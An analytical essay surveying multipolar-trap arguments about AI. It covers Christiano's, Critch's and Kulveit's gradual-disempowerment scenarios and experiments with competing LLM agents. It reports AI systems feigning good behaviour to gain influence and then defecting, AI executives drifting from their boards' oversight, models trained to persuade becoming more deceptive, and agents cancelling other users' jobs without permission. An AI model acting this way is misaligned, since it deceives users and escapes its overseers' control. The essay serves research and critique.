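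Alexander argues that an economy could keep running without customers. He describes a loop of two companies, one that turns steel into mining robots and one that uses mining robots to get steel. Suppose a robot takes ten tonnes of steel to build and mines twelve tonnes before it wears out. The number of robots then grows by 20% with each generation, even though nobody wants the steel or the robots, and after 38 generations there are about a thousand times as many.

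He also saw the obvious objection that people founded the first companies and own the rest, directly or through other companies, so they should always be the "stockholders of last resort". He thought a loop could start only by accident, perhaps because each company in a long chain fell slightly short in serving the one before it. If each company preserved 99% of the goals passed down to it, a chain of a hundred would preserve about 37% of the original goals. This assumes that the owners at the start of the chain never check what happens at the end.

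Alexander didn't expect this future, because he thought a superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory before companies could build an economy around AI. He credits Nick Land as an inspiration for the essay but warns that he may have misread him.

### Getting what you measure

Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) reaches a similar place by another route. Trial and error works well for any goal that people can measure quickly. A political campaign can test a thousand messages on Bob and keep the ones that make him likelier to vote for Alice. It can't discover in the same way whether electing Alice would help to create the society Bob wants. Christiano expects machine learning to make persuading Bob much easier without doing nearly as much to help him decide. The same gap appears elsewhere:

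| What people can measure | What they want | How the measure can improve without the result |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints about crime | Less crime | Police suppress complaints and hide their failures |
| Profit | Companies that benefit customers | Companies manipulate customers and capture regulators |
| Wealth on paper | Influence over the world | Advisers convince investors that their money has had an effect |
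| Apparent success of new laws | Solutions to real problems | Officials make the problems harder to see |

People would notice these failures and correct the measures for a while. But the systems would grow too complicated for anyone to understand, and people would need AI to correct them, again by trial and error. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". There might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer for a time. A country that slowed down would also fall behind the others.

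The post also describes a more violent ending, in which some AI systems learn to seek influence. They behave well while doing so gains them influence, then stop during a war or a cyberattack, when people are too dependent on them to recover. Those systems would be culprits in a fairly ordinary sense. In both endings, people have failed to build AI that tries to do what its users intend.

### Critch's companies

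In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells stories in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or machine is the cause. A process is robust, in Critch's sense, if it continues after a disturbance, and agent-agnostic if it hardly matters who carries out each step. Friends walking to a restaurant are a harmless example. If one stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and she catches up, and different people may lead at different times. It may even be easier to persuade the whole group not to go than to keep one person away.

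Critch's main story goes like this:

1. Software companies sell an AI assistant that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do almost their entire job.
2. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all of them adopt it.
3. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other, because they can agree deals faster. Between them they supply materials, buildings, electricity and robots, and soon they need nothing from outside.
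4. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Goods become very cheap.
5. The companies stop using banks, which are too slow, and regulators can no longer follow the money. Lawyers struggle to show that anyone has suffered harm, since customers are getting wonderful bargains.
6. People finally realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival. By then, everyone depends on the companies' factories, which are too well defended for anyone to shut down.
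7. The companies use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't.

In another version, software replaces engineers before managers. In a third, the banks automate themselves and keep the companies as customers, while countries with strict rules lose business to countries with loose ones. Each version ends the same way. Critch's war story has a similar structure. Two countries each promise to annihilate any attacker, and a faulty warning system reports an attack. It makes little difference whether a machine or an officer under standing orders launches the weapons.

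If Critch is right, fixing or closing one company won't help much, because another will take its place. Critch wants developers to align individual systems, but also to weaken the pressure on all of them, for instance through new ways for companies to cooperate. Critch advises readers against treating the process itself as an agent, which avoids the problem Alexander creates by writing that Moloch wants people dead. The stories explain what robustness would mean, but they aren't evidence that the real economy has it, because Critch wrote every version to end the same way.

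### Would well-aligned AIs allow it?

Christiano, replying to Critch, couldn't see why AI systems that served their owners would let a catastrophe happen. An AI executive trying to help a company's shareholders would explain to the board where things were heading and seek an agreement with other companies, because a catastrophe would be as bad for its goals as for theirs. Machines that can secure electricity for their factories can put the same effort into securing oxygen for their owners. Christiano concluded that the systems in Critch's story must be misaligned in the usual way, so the remedy is to align them.

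He also thought that looking after people would cost a company very little of its competitive strength. Suppose most owners reinvest 99% of their income, and one reinvests only 95% so that she can live well. If wealth grows in proportion to the share reinvested, then by the time everyone else's wealth has grown 10,000-fold, hers will have changed relative to theirs by a factor of:

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

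She has lost about a third of her relative position (Christiano's rougher estimate was a half), but she is nearly 7,000 times richer than when she started.

Critch answered with a story about a company whose AI executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the directors want. The meetings slow the company down, so the directors tell it to hold fewer of them. It warns them that its decisions will suit them less well, and they tell it to go ahead anyway. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none can make that happen. To Christiano, an executive that drifts from its owners' wishes whenever they stop watching is a textbook case of misalignment. Much of this dispute is about what the word "misalignment" covers. In practice, a rule requiring the meetings might be enough if they take a few people a couple of days, but people need better alignment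 methods if the meetings take as much work as training the system did.

Carl Shulman, the co-author of the race model, added that a handful of governments hold most of the world's power and have regulated companies for much less serious reasons than extinction. Honest AI advisers would tell those governments' leaders that they were about to die. This is a strong objection to the story of the companies, because the story requires every government to fail. Critch was unconvinced. Critch's personal estimate in 2021 was at least a 10% chance of extinction this century through competing cultures giving up control, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single AI. By 2024 Critch's personal estimate for extinction through a gradual loss of control had risen to about 50%.

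### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case that people could lose control without any AI seizing it. It also uses the example of coffee. A shopper can buy a cup because she has money, and she has money mainly because she can do useful work. People also influence society deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions serve people mostly because they can't function without human labour and thought. People easily overlook how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

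In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. If AI does most of the work, wages stop reaching households, and households lose their say over what companies produce. Some of this could happen before AI can do the work. Students won't spend years learning a skill that software may soon make redundant, and the resulting shortage of skilled workers gives employers another reason to buy the software. In the milder outcome, people are richer than today but direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the harsher one, automated companies outbid people for land and energy, and food becomes unaffordable while entertainment costs almost nothing.

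Culture has also depended on people. Many ideas spread because they help the people who hold them. Harmful ideas spread too, but an ideology that destroyed its followers would usually disappear with them. If AI systems can create ideas and pass them to each other, that limit no longer applies. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in a model from a different company.

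Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, which has given rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator has to worry that soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and policed by machines would need its people less. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to states that live on oil money and can ignore their citizens. The evidence on oil is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, and the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over many decades, found in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals generally hadn't made them more authoritarian. But every oil state still needs human soldiers and officials, so even reassuring evidence about oil wouldn't settle what happens when a government needs neither.

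### How one failure spreads

Each of these systems can influence the others for any purpose, though people usually expect them to correct one another, as when a government regulates a polluting company. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. An automated company could likewise spend its profits on weakening the rules that protect human workers, then use the extra profit to lobby harder.

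Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everybody an income. People can buy food again, but they now depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes and has to spend money on each of them. If people then ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI, it gains power over what they read and watch. If they give voters more power over the government instead, manipulated voters can do more damage.

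Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure disempowerment before it is complete. In the economy, they would track AI's share of output, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money it spends unsupervised. In culture, they would measure how much popular material comes mainly from AI and how deeply people become attached to AI companions. In politics, they would track AI's role in courts, lawmaking and the security forces, and use the complexity of new laws as a rough sign of whether citizens can still understand them.

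Kulveit and colleagues also suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of property and taxing AI revenue progressively. Most of these measures give up some of AI's benefits, so companies will try to avoid them, and countries that adopt them alone may fall behind. The authors therefore regard limits on AI mainly as a way to buy time. They have more hope for AI delegates that could represent ordinary people at machine speed, and for research into keeping whole institutions, as well as individual AI systems, in line with human interests. They say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

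### What the argument owes to Moloch

Kulveit and colleagues cite Alexander's later essay, "Ascended Economy?", twice, but they don't cite "Meditations on Moloch". They also cite Christiano's post and a 2023 paper by Critch and Stuart Russell that retells the story of the automated companies. Critch credits "Ascended Economy?" and also names "Meditations on Moloch", because more than one colleague had thought of it on hearing the stories. Critch wrongly says that the Moloch essay doesn't directly mention AI.

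The arguments are still similar. In both, organisations treat people well because they need them, and an organisation that keeps people it no longer needs loses to one that doesn't. *Gradual Disempowerment* also explains why governments and cultures, as well as employers, have needed people, and how losing influence over one makes it harder to keep influence over the others. It assumes less than Alexander's forecast, because it requires only that people become unnecessary, not that competition destroys every value or that AIs multiply until they are poor. The remedies differ even more. Alexander's Gardener would leave people with no power unless they could still direct it, and Kulveit and colleagues would count that loss of power as the problem rather than the solution.

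### Do owners and voters keep control?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could still have income after they stop earning wages. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, copying the AIs will probably push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments can tax anything left over. People with money would still decide which goods and culture succeeded.

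"People" here could mean a small group. The poorer half of American households owns about 2.5% of household wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone earned the same return, that half would receive about 2.5% of the income. Davidson accepts this and expects power to become concentrated among owners, executives and officials. That would be a disaster for most people, but some would benefit, and those who had lobbied for it would be culprits.

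The claim that the owners would lose power too is harder to defend. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was powerful at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs. Owners also have to trust the AIs that run their companies if they can't follow what the companies do. One of the paper's co-authors, replying to a sceptical reader, expected that the most important change would be people granting rights to AIs. If those rights included property, income would no longer have to go to a human owner.

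The same reader asked why no politician would win an election by promising to stop building gold statues of AI gods while people starved. In a working democracy, somebody probably would. David Duvenaud, another co-author, has argued that millions of unemployed citizens with no bargaining power might become full-time activists, and that governments that restricted their liberties could then outcompete those that didn't. Elections help only while they remain free, and pickers have leverage from threatening to strike only until robots can replace them.

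### Could aligned AI help people coordinate?

Davidson thinks cooperation could prevent gradual disempowerment. The leaders of the United States and China and the heads of the main AI companies are a small group who deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. With truthful AI advisers, they would know they were about to lose power and would have strong reason to prevent it. Davidson thinks all of humanity could still lose control even if developers solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

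Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees, although he had argued that people usually resist Moloch rather well. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if every AI is aligned with its user, because people will keep choosing to give AIs more power. In one reply to Davidson, a sceptic asks whom a government's AIs would be aligned with. If they serve the state as an institution, officials may end up approving decisions they no longer make. If they serve the president personally, the country has become a dictatorship. Another sceptic, in a separate comment, imagines an honest AI telling a user that only sweeping reform of the government can save him, but declining to advise him on destabilising it, because that would be illegal and the AI's overseers side with the government.

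Truthful advice is also useless to people who don't want it. Davidson, trying to make the best case for the other side, pictures about twenty leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. Many customers prefer an AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers. Those who insist on the truth use AI more cautiously, so they start fewer companies and lose influence. This story is more convincing than one in which nobody notices anything, because it explains why warnings would fail. But it requires the AIs to be somewhat misaligned, and Davidson doubts the misalignment would last if millions of capable systems were working on alignment.

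Davidson also suggests that people could wait and deal with the problem as it appears, when they would know more and have more capable AI to help. That works for damage people can undo, but less well if they first lose the bargaining power they would need to correct the problem later.

Others question whether losing control would be bad. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep decisions from AIs that are wiser and better motivated than people. Matthew Barnett, replying to Kulveit's forum post of *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), points out that few people regret the decline of the aristocracy. But the aristocrats lost power to other people and kept the protection of the law. Whether a similar handover to AIs would be acceptable depends on what happens to the people who give up power and whether the AIs have lives worth caring about.

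### Models and early evidence

Nobody has tested the whole argument, which mostly concerns changes that haven't happened yet. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple economic model, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which machines take over a growing share of tasks. In the model, wages rise at first, because automation makes the remaining human work more valuable, then collapse before machines can do every task. If the model is right, good wages in the early years don't show that people are safe.

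*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one route from capable AI through widespread use and job losses to people being unable to afford basic necessities. It classifies this as an unintentional risk involving many agents. Much of the remedy it proposes comes late in this sequence, when society manages how it adopts AI and makes sure people's needs are met. These measures would keep people fed, but as the example of the state-paid income shows, they wouldn't by themselves preserve people's influence.

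*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people lose power. This assumption may not hold, because mass unemployment could reduce the sales that pay for new data centres, or angry voters could block construction while they still had the power to do so.

The most direct evidence so far concerns individuals. In January 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They looked for cases in which the AI might distort a user's view of reality, replace the user's own judgment of what matters, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations but were more common when people asked about relationships and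 other personal matters, and the overall problem had grown over time. Users also gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for such harm, so a company that trains its models to earn high ratings may end up producing more of them.

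## Experiments with AI agents that compete or share resources

A company that trains a model on users' ratings keeps the kinds of answer people prefer. El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects honesty by training language models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. Their paper, *Moloch's Bargain*, takes its name from Alexander's essay. Other researchers have given groups of AI agents a lake, a budget or a calendar to share. Many of these groups did badly, but often for reasons largely unrelated to competition.

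### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 electronics products, a model wrote two sales pitches. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty customers with different biographies, who chose between the pitches and explained their choices. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the pitch that most customers preferred. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' explanations. For the other two tasks, the models wrote campaign messages from candidates' biographies and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to stay truthful.

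Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates and events, while GPT-4o checked the messages for harm. The table shows the results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean training made no difference.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
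| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric rose too, from about 27% to 30% of Qwen's campaign messages and from 23% to 25% of Llama's. In their summary, El and Zou report relative changes, which sound much larger. Their 14% rise in deceptive marketing means that the number of Llama's pitches that misrepresented the product rose from about 23 to 27 in 1,024. They also pair that rise with a 6.3% gain in sales that came from the other training method, and their election figures combine a gain by Llama with harms by Qwen. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts tripled, which is a big effect on any measure, but Llama's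 posts became more accurate.

The harms also depended on how El and Zou described the simulated audience. When they used age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of biographies, training still helped models win more contests and increased misrepresentation and populism on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

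It is unclear how much the dishonesty helped the models win. Even if each additional misleading pitch turned an even contest into a certain victory, three or four more per thousand would add less than 0.2 percentage points to Llama's win rate, which rose by 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed a great deal of exaggeration, Llama's gain came mostly from something else. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can become more dishonest as it learns to persuade, but not that an honest seller would lose, which Alexander's principle requires.

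Real people found the trained Llama model more persuasive, choosing its product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they only reported which description made them more likely to buy. The simulated customers couldn't look up a product, return it or warn anyone else, and no seller risked a fine or a bad reputation. In training, both pitches came from the same model, so no rival could respond and no honest firm could go bankrupt. The study tests whether keeping the winning messages also keeps harmful traits, which is one part of selection pressure, but it doesn't test collective action failure because it doesn't measure whether sellers as a group end up worse off.

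In a bargaining experiment, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) trained agents to maximise their own gains, without any special reward for deception. The agents became better bargainers and less honest, both as buyers and as sellers. When both sides had this training, their combined benefit fell, much as it does in the prisoner's dilemma when both prisoners testify.

Training can also make models more honest. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), one model deceived people in 21% of cases at first, in 23–25% after training that favoured the business, and in 17–18% after training that favoured honesty. The differences are small, and the researchers treat them only as a sign of the effect's direction. Still, a developer that wants an honest sales agent can train for one, if it will accept any resulting loss of sales.

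### Copying whoever earns most

A fuller test of selection pressure needs competitors that can replace one another. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) told three models to write strategies for group games that were either selfish or served the group. They then simulated 512 users, who each picked a model and one of the two attitudes. After every round of games, users tended to copy someone who had earned more.

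In one game, each player can keep a unit of money or put it into a pot, which doubles and is shared equally. In a group of *n*, contributing a unit therefore costs the player:

1 − 2/*n*

That is half a unit in a group of four and about 0.97 units in a group of 64, so larger groups reduce each contributor's return, as Olson described. The table shows how well the users were doing after 2,000 generations of copying, on a scale from the worst possible total (0%) to the best (100%).

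| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a shared pot | 65% | 4% |
| Paying to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

In the large groups, between 81% and 91% of users ended up with selfish agents. Small groups did better partly because of chance. If half of all users have cooperative agents, about one in 16 random groups of four will contain only cooperators, while a random group of 64 almost never will. A group made up only of cooperators can earn enough that other users imitate it.

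These results show that strategies written by current models can decline under selection much as the theory predicts. But Willis and colleagues built the selection into the simulation. The simulated users care only about earnings and switch freely, and the agents are anonymous and can't talk to each other.

### From GovSim to newer models

Fishing simulations test collective action failure more directly. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best known, GovSim, in which five AI agents shared a lake holding 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately chose their catches and then talked. The remaining fish doubled, up to the lake's limit of 100 tons. The agents could therefore take ten tons each every month, or 120 tons each over a year. If they took 20 tons each in the first month, they emptied the lake and got nothing more.

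Several of the fifteen models did that. The best, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for a year in 53.3% of runs, averaged over the lake and two equivalent games about sheep and river pollution. Letting agents talk to each other and prompting them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did both reduced overuse. Adding a greedy newcomer lowered GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3%.

GovSim has the structure of a collective action failure, but Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the collapses to poor foresight. Even a selfish agent should have hesitated to empty the lake at the start. If the other four took ten tons each, it could take the remaining 60 tons at once, but that is only half of what it could catch by fishing sustainably all year.

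Newer models generally do better, though the comparison is rough because the rules differ. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight newer models in a version where each agent needs seven tons of fish a round to survive. When fish were plentiful, the lake lasted all twelve rounds in 72.5% of runs. This figure somewhat overstates the models' success, because agents that starve stop fishing. Mistral Large 3 preserved the lake in every run, but on average only 1.6 of its five agents survived.

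The lake lasted without any agent starving in 52.5% of runs. When Rehm let the agents write laws as short programs and vote on them, the share rose to 75%, although the gain isn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from succeeding in none of its five runs to succeeding in four.

Self-government hardly helped when Rehm shrank the lake until it could yield only 28 tons a round, enough for four agents but not five. The agents wrote laws expelling a member and then voted most of them down. Letting one agent impose laws without a vote raised the success rate from 2.5% to 15%, while a stocked treasury raised it to 27.5%. Cooperation alone can't remove this shortage, which resembles Malthusian dynamics except that the agents don't multiply. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) also found that scarcity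 mattered a great deal, since overload almost vanished when the shared resource was abundant.

Unequal power can undo cooperation even among capable models. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, had four agents draw money from a pool that regrew each round. Taking $3 earned an agent one point but reduced every agent's share of the pool by 0.75, so the taker gained a net 0.25 while the other three lost a total of 2.25. With equal power, five of the six models tested, including GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o, preserved the pool in every run. GPT-4o's success suggests that this game was easier than GovSim. Borah then let one agent, the "king", move last and take as much as it liked. Under this rule, GPT-5's groups failed in every run, while groups of the older GPT-4o still succeeded every time.

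### One agent each, or one for everyone

In GovSim the agents fish for themselves. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different user. It compared teams of these agents, whose members could message one another, with a single coordinator that served every user. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5.

| What the users share | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
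|---|---|---|---|
| A budget for AI computing | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of accepted code, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| A group meal or trip | One user's special request honoured | About twice the team's rate | – |

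The computing budget looks most like Alexander's polluted lake. In one scenario, the users wanted 288 million tokens (the units of text in which AI companies measure use) but had only 100 million. Teams spent some tokens on jobs that never finished. Many agents also did nothing. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four agents to sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, but the runs in which this happened usually scored higher.

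At the clinic, Opus 5 agents often booked urgent patients for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. Clearer instructions, including one to book a same-day visit, raised their success rate to 95.3%, higher than the coordinator's. In the group orders, the agent placing the order had almost always been sent the special request, but the message had reached its working context before it paid in only 47–67% of cases. When payment was blocked until the agent had read its messages, 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers simply ran them again.

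These two remedies didn't change the users' competing interests, so hesitation and missed messages probably explain much of the damage there. The computing budget may involve a real collective action failure, but the scores don't show whether any agent would have gained by changing only its own behaviour. None of the four settings tests selection pressure, because no agent replaces another. The coordinator also had the advantage of seeing every request, and people with conflicting interests may not agree to share a coordinator.

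A traffic experiment gives a clearer case of a bad result that isn't a trap. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) warned 50 GPT agents that others might follow the same routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty, and the average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes. The outcome wasn't an equilibrium, because any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone.

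Agents built on the same model may only need a reason to choose differently. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running a model called Sol finished an average of 6 out of 8 jobs. They finished 7.25 when each agent received a different number and 5.12 when all nine received the same number.

### Teams with a shared goal

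Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, removed conflicting interests altogether. Every agent in a team ran on the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 27 of them would cost at least:

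(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500)/100 = $1,445 per patient

The agents therefore had to choose between saving money and saving lives, and teams gave more weight to money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five points or less for two other models.

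Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it endangered patients, or try to fix it when they did notice. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap. No agent gained by neglecting the patients and none replaced a more careful colleague, so this is neither a collective action failure nor selection pressure.

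Group chats and mutual reviews didn't reliably help. It worked better to make one programmer responsible for safety and let it change anyone's code, though the benefit varied across models. A written safety specification alone helped modestly, apparently by making the programmers more cautious. The most reliable remedy was to combine the specification with a programmer in charge of safety, which gives one agent authority over only a single project.

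Diffusion of responsibility explained less in a second task, where agents built a news recommender that had to balance accuracy against popularity. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, three points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't judge how safely a team of agents will behave by testing one agent alone or by testing the team on a different task.

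## Multipolar traps in metacrisis and Game B thought

A loose network of podcasters, writers and former technology executives wants to change the incentives of an entire civilisation without handing power to a superintelligence. They use the term "metacrisis" for the idea that many global risks, from nuclear war to dangerous AI, share a few underlying causes, including multipolar traps. They call a civilisation free of those causes Game B, and the present one Game A.

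### From a political party to Game B

Jim Rutt was technology chief of a large publishing company and later chaired the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for research on complex systems. In 2012 he wrote a paper on what was wrong with society and sent it first to Jordan Hall, a technology entrepreneur he had met through the institute. They describe what followed in a podcast interview, Denizen's *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*. Eight or nine people met that September in Staunton, Virginia, and decided to found a political party, although they knew nothing about running one. The Emancipation Party's programme included a guaranteed income, a new monetary system and an end to the war on drugs. The members soon concluded that its ten reforms wouldn't be enough. Game B, which they had drawn on a whiteboard as a ramp leading people into the party, became the main project, and the party declined.

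Then the group fell out. Some members wanted to redesign institutions, while others thought people had to change themselves first, for instance through meditation or psychedelics. Rutt finds it ironic that people designing a civilisation couldn't hold together a group of a hundred at most. He admits they had never discussed how to govern themselves. He told them to go into "spore mode", scattering like the spores of a fern until conditions improved. Interest revived in 2018, and a Facebook group he had set up for the original members grew to several thousand people.

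Hall explains Game A through prehistory in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 8*. For tens of thousands of years people lived in bands of up to about 150, where everyone knew each other and cheating was hard to hide. Once people had filled the available land, groups had to compete, and some learned to organise much larger numbers through fixed roles such as king and priest. These societies overwhelmed the bands. But nobody can watch everyone in a large society, so families and factions learn to exploit it. The society adds rules to stop them, but these leave new gaps to exploit.

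Hall thinks every Game A society eventually collapses, and he cites the rise and fall of China's dynasties as an example. The example is weaker than it looks, because each major dynasty took over much of the previous one's bureaucracy and farmland, so a large society continued even when its government fell.

### Where they got "multipolar trap"

Daniel Schmachtenberger, the network's best-known thinker, worked on the theory with Hall and the philosopher Forrest Landry after the first group broke up. He later co-founded the Consilience Project with Zak Stein, who writes about education. The project tries to improve public understanding of catastrophic risks and technology.

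Schmachtenberger repeatedly uses the term "multipolar trap" in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. The conversation seems to be from about 2019, since he mentions Brazil's new president and Elon Musk's appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast a few months earlier. He defines the trap as a general form of the tragedy of the commons, the arms race and the race to the bottom, but mentions neither Alexander nor Moloch. Rutt attributes the idea to Schmachtenberger and recommends Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action*.

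These circles were therefore using the term about five years after Alexander's essay. The Wider Angle's *Metacrisis*, a history of the concept, infers that Alexander probably influenced Schmachtenberger, who spoke of Moloch in a YouTube video in 2020. This influence is likely because Alexander seems to have coined the phrase, but it is inferred rather than acknowledged.

The term "metacrisis" has a separate history. In 2011, David Lane and a co-author described a "social meta-crisis" behind the financial, energy and climate crises, and traced it to the way society organises innovation. Others, including Stein, look for root causes in education, culture and people's sense of meaning. Schmachtenberger doesn't dismiss these but puts more weight on incentives. He argues that an AI company with a wise and careful culture would probably lose its market to a reckless one.

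### Win-lose games and powerful technology

His main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In a win-lose game, one group gets ahead at the expense of its rivals or of something everyone shares, such as the air.
2. Animals can compete like this without wrecking their surroundings, because predators and prey improve slowly and together.
3. People improve their tools much faster than the rest of nature can adapt.
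4. When one group gains from a new tool, its rivals copy it and improve on it, so everyone's power keeps growing.
5. The harm people do grows with their power, but the Earth can absorb only a limited amount.
6. Nobody can stop technology from advancing.

Conclusion: people must replace win-lose competition, or it will destroy them.

He says the strongest lion is perhaps twice as powerful as an ordinary one, while a president with nuclear weapons can kill billions of times as many people as an ordinary citizen. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* concludes that such games "self terminate".

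If the fifth step is right, better defences only delay the point at which harm exceeds what the world can absorb. Suppose the harm doubles every 25 years and the world can absorb eight times today's amount. Harm reaches that limit in 75 years, and doubling the limit adds only 25 more. But harm doesn't have to grow with power. Between 1970 and 2020, American companies kept competing as hard as before under stricter rules, and the economy more than tripled while emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, fell by over 90%.

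Rutt put this kind of objection to Schmachtenberger, proposing a carbon tax that starts at $50 a ton and rises by $10 a year to $200, a tariff on goods from countries without such a tax, and a 200% tax on advertising. Schmachtenberger replied that taming markets through government is "formally impossible". He argued that companies losing money under a law will pay to change it or move abroad, and that countries refusing the tax will trade with each other and pull ahead.

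These obstacles are real, but they don't amount to a proof. The European Union has since adopted a carbon charge on imports such as steel and cement. Schmachtenberger sounds less absolute in ServiceSpace's *Multi-polar Traps*, an edited dialogue with Nate Hagens, who writes about energy and the economy. He says countries can use laws to prevent most multipolar traps within their borders, as when police keep loggers out of a national park, but that governance between countries is missing.

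### The third attractor

If nothing fundamental changes, Schmachtenberger sees two likely outcomes, catastrophe or a government that watches everyone. The surveillance would follow because ordinary policing comes too late once a few people can build a weapon able to kill millions. He calls the alternative the third attractor, borrowing a term from the study of complex systems for a condition that a system tends to settle into. It is a civilisation that avoids both catastrophe and tyranny by combining wisdom with the ability to coordinate worldwide.

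He doubts that a surveillance state would last anyway. He argues that tight control stifles invention, so such a state would fail to keep up with a changing world. That may be true of a single country, but a global surveillance state would have no rivals to overtake it, so it could last a very long time even if it invented little.

His diagnosis is close to Alexander's, but his remedy is very different. He wants institutions in which people no longer gain by harming each other, rather than a Gardener.

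Part of this is a different way of making decisions. Talking to Future Thinkers, he describes a vote on a bridge that would shorten people's journey to work but kill owls and damage fisheries. A vote divides the town into winners and losers. He proposes that people first pool what they know and look for a plan that suits everybody, such as moving the bridge, or moving the one company whose staff need to cross. This is good advice when such a plan exists, but it won't help when two governments want the same island.

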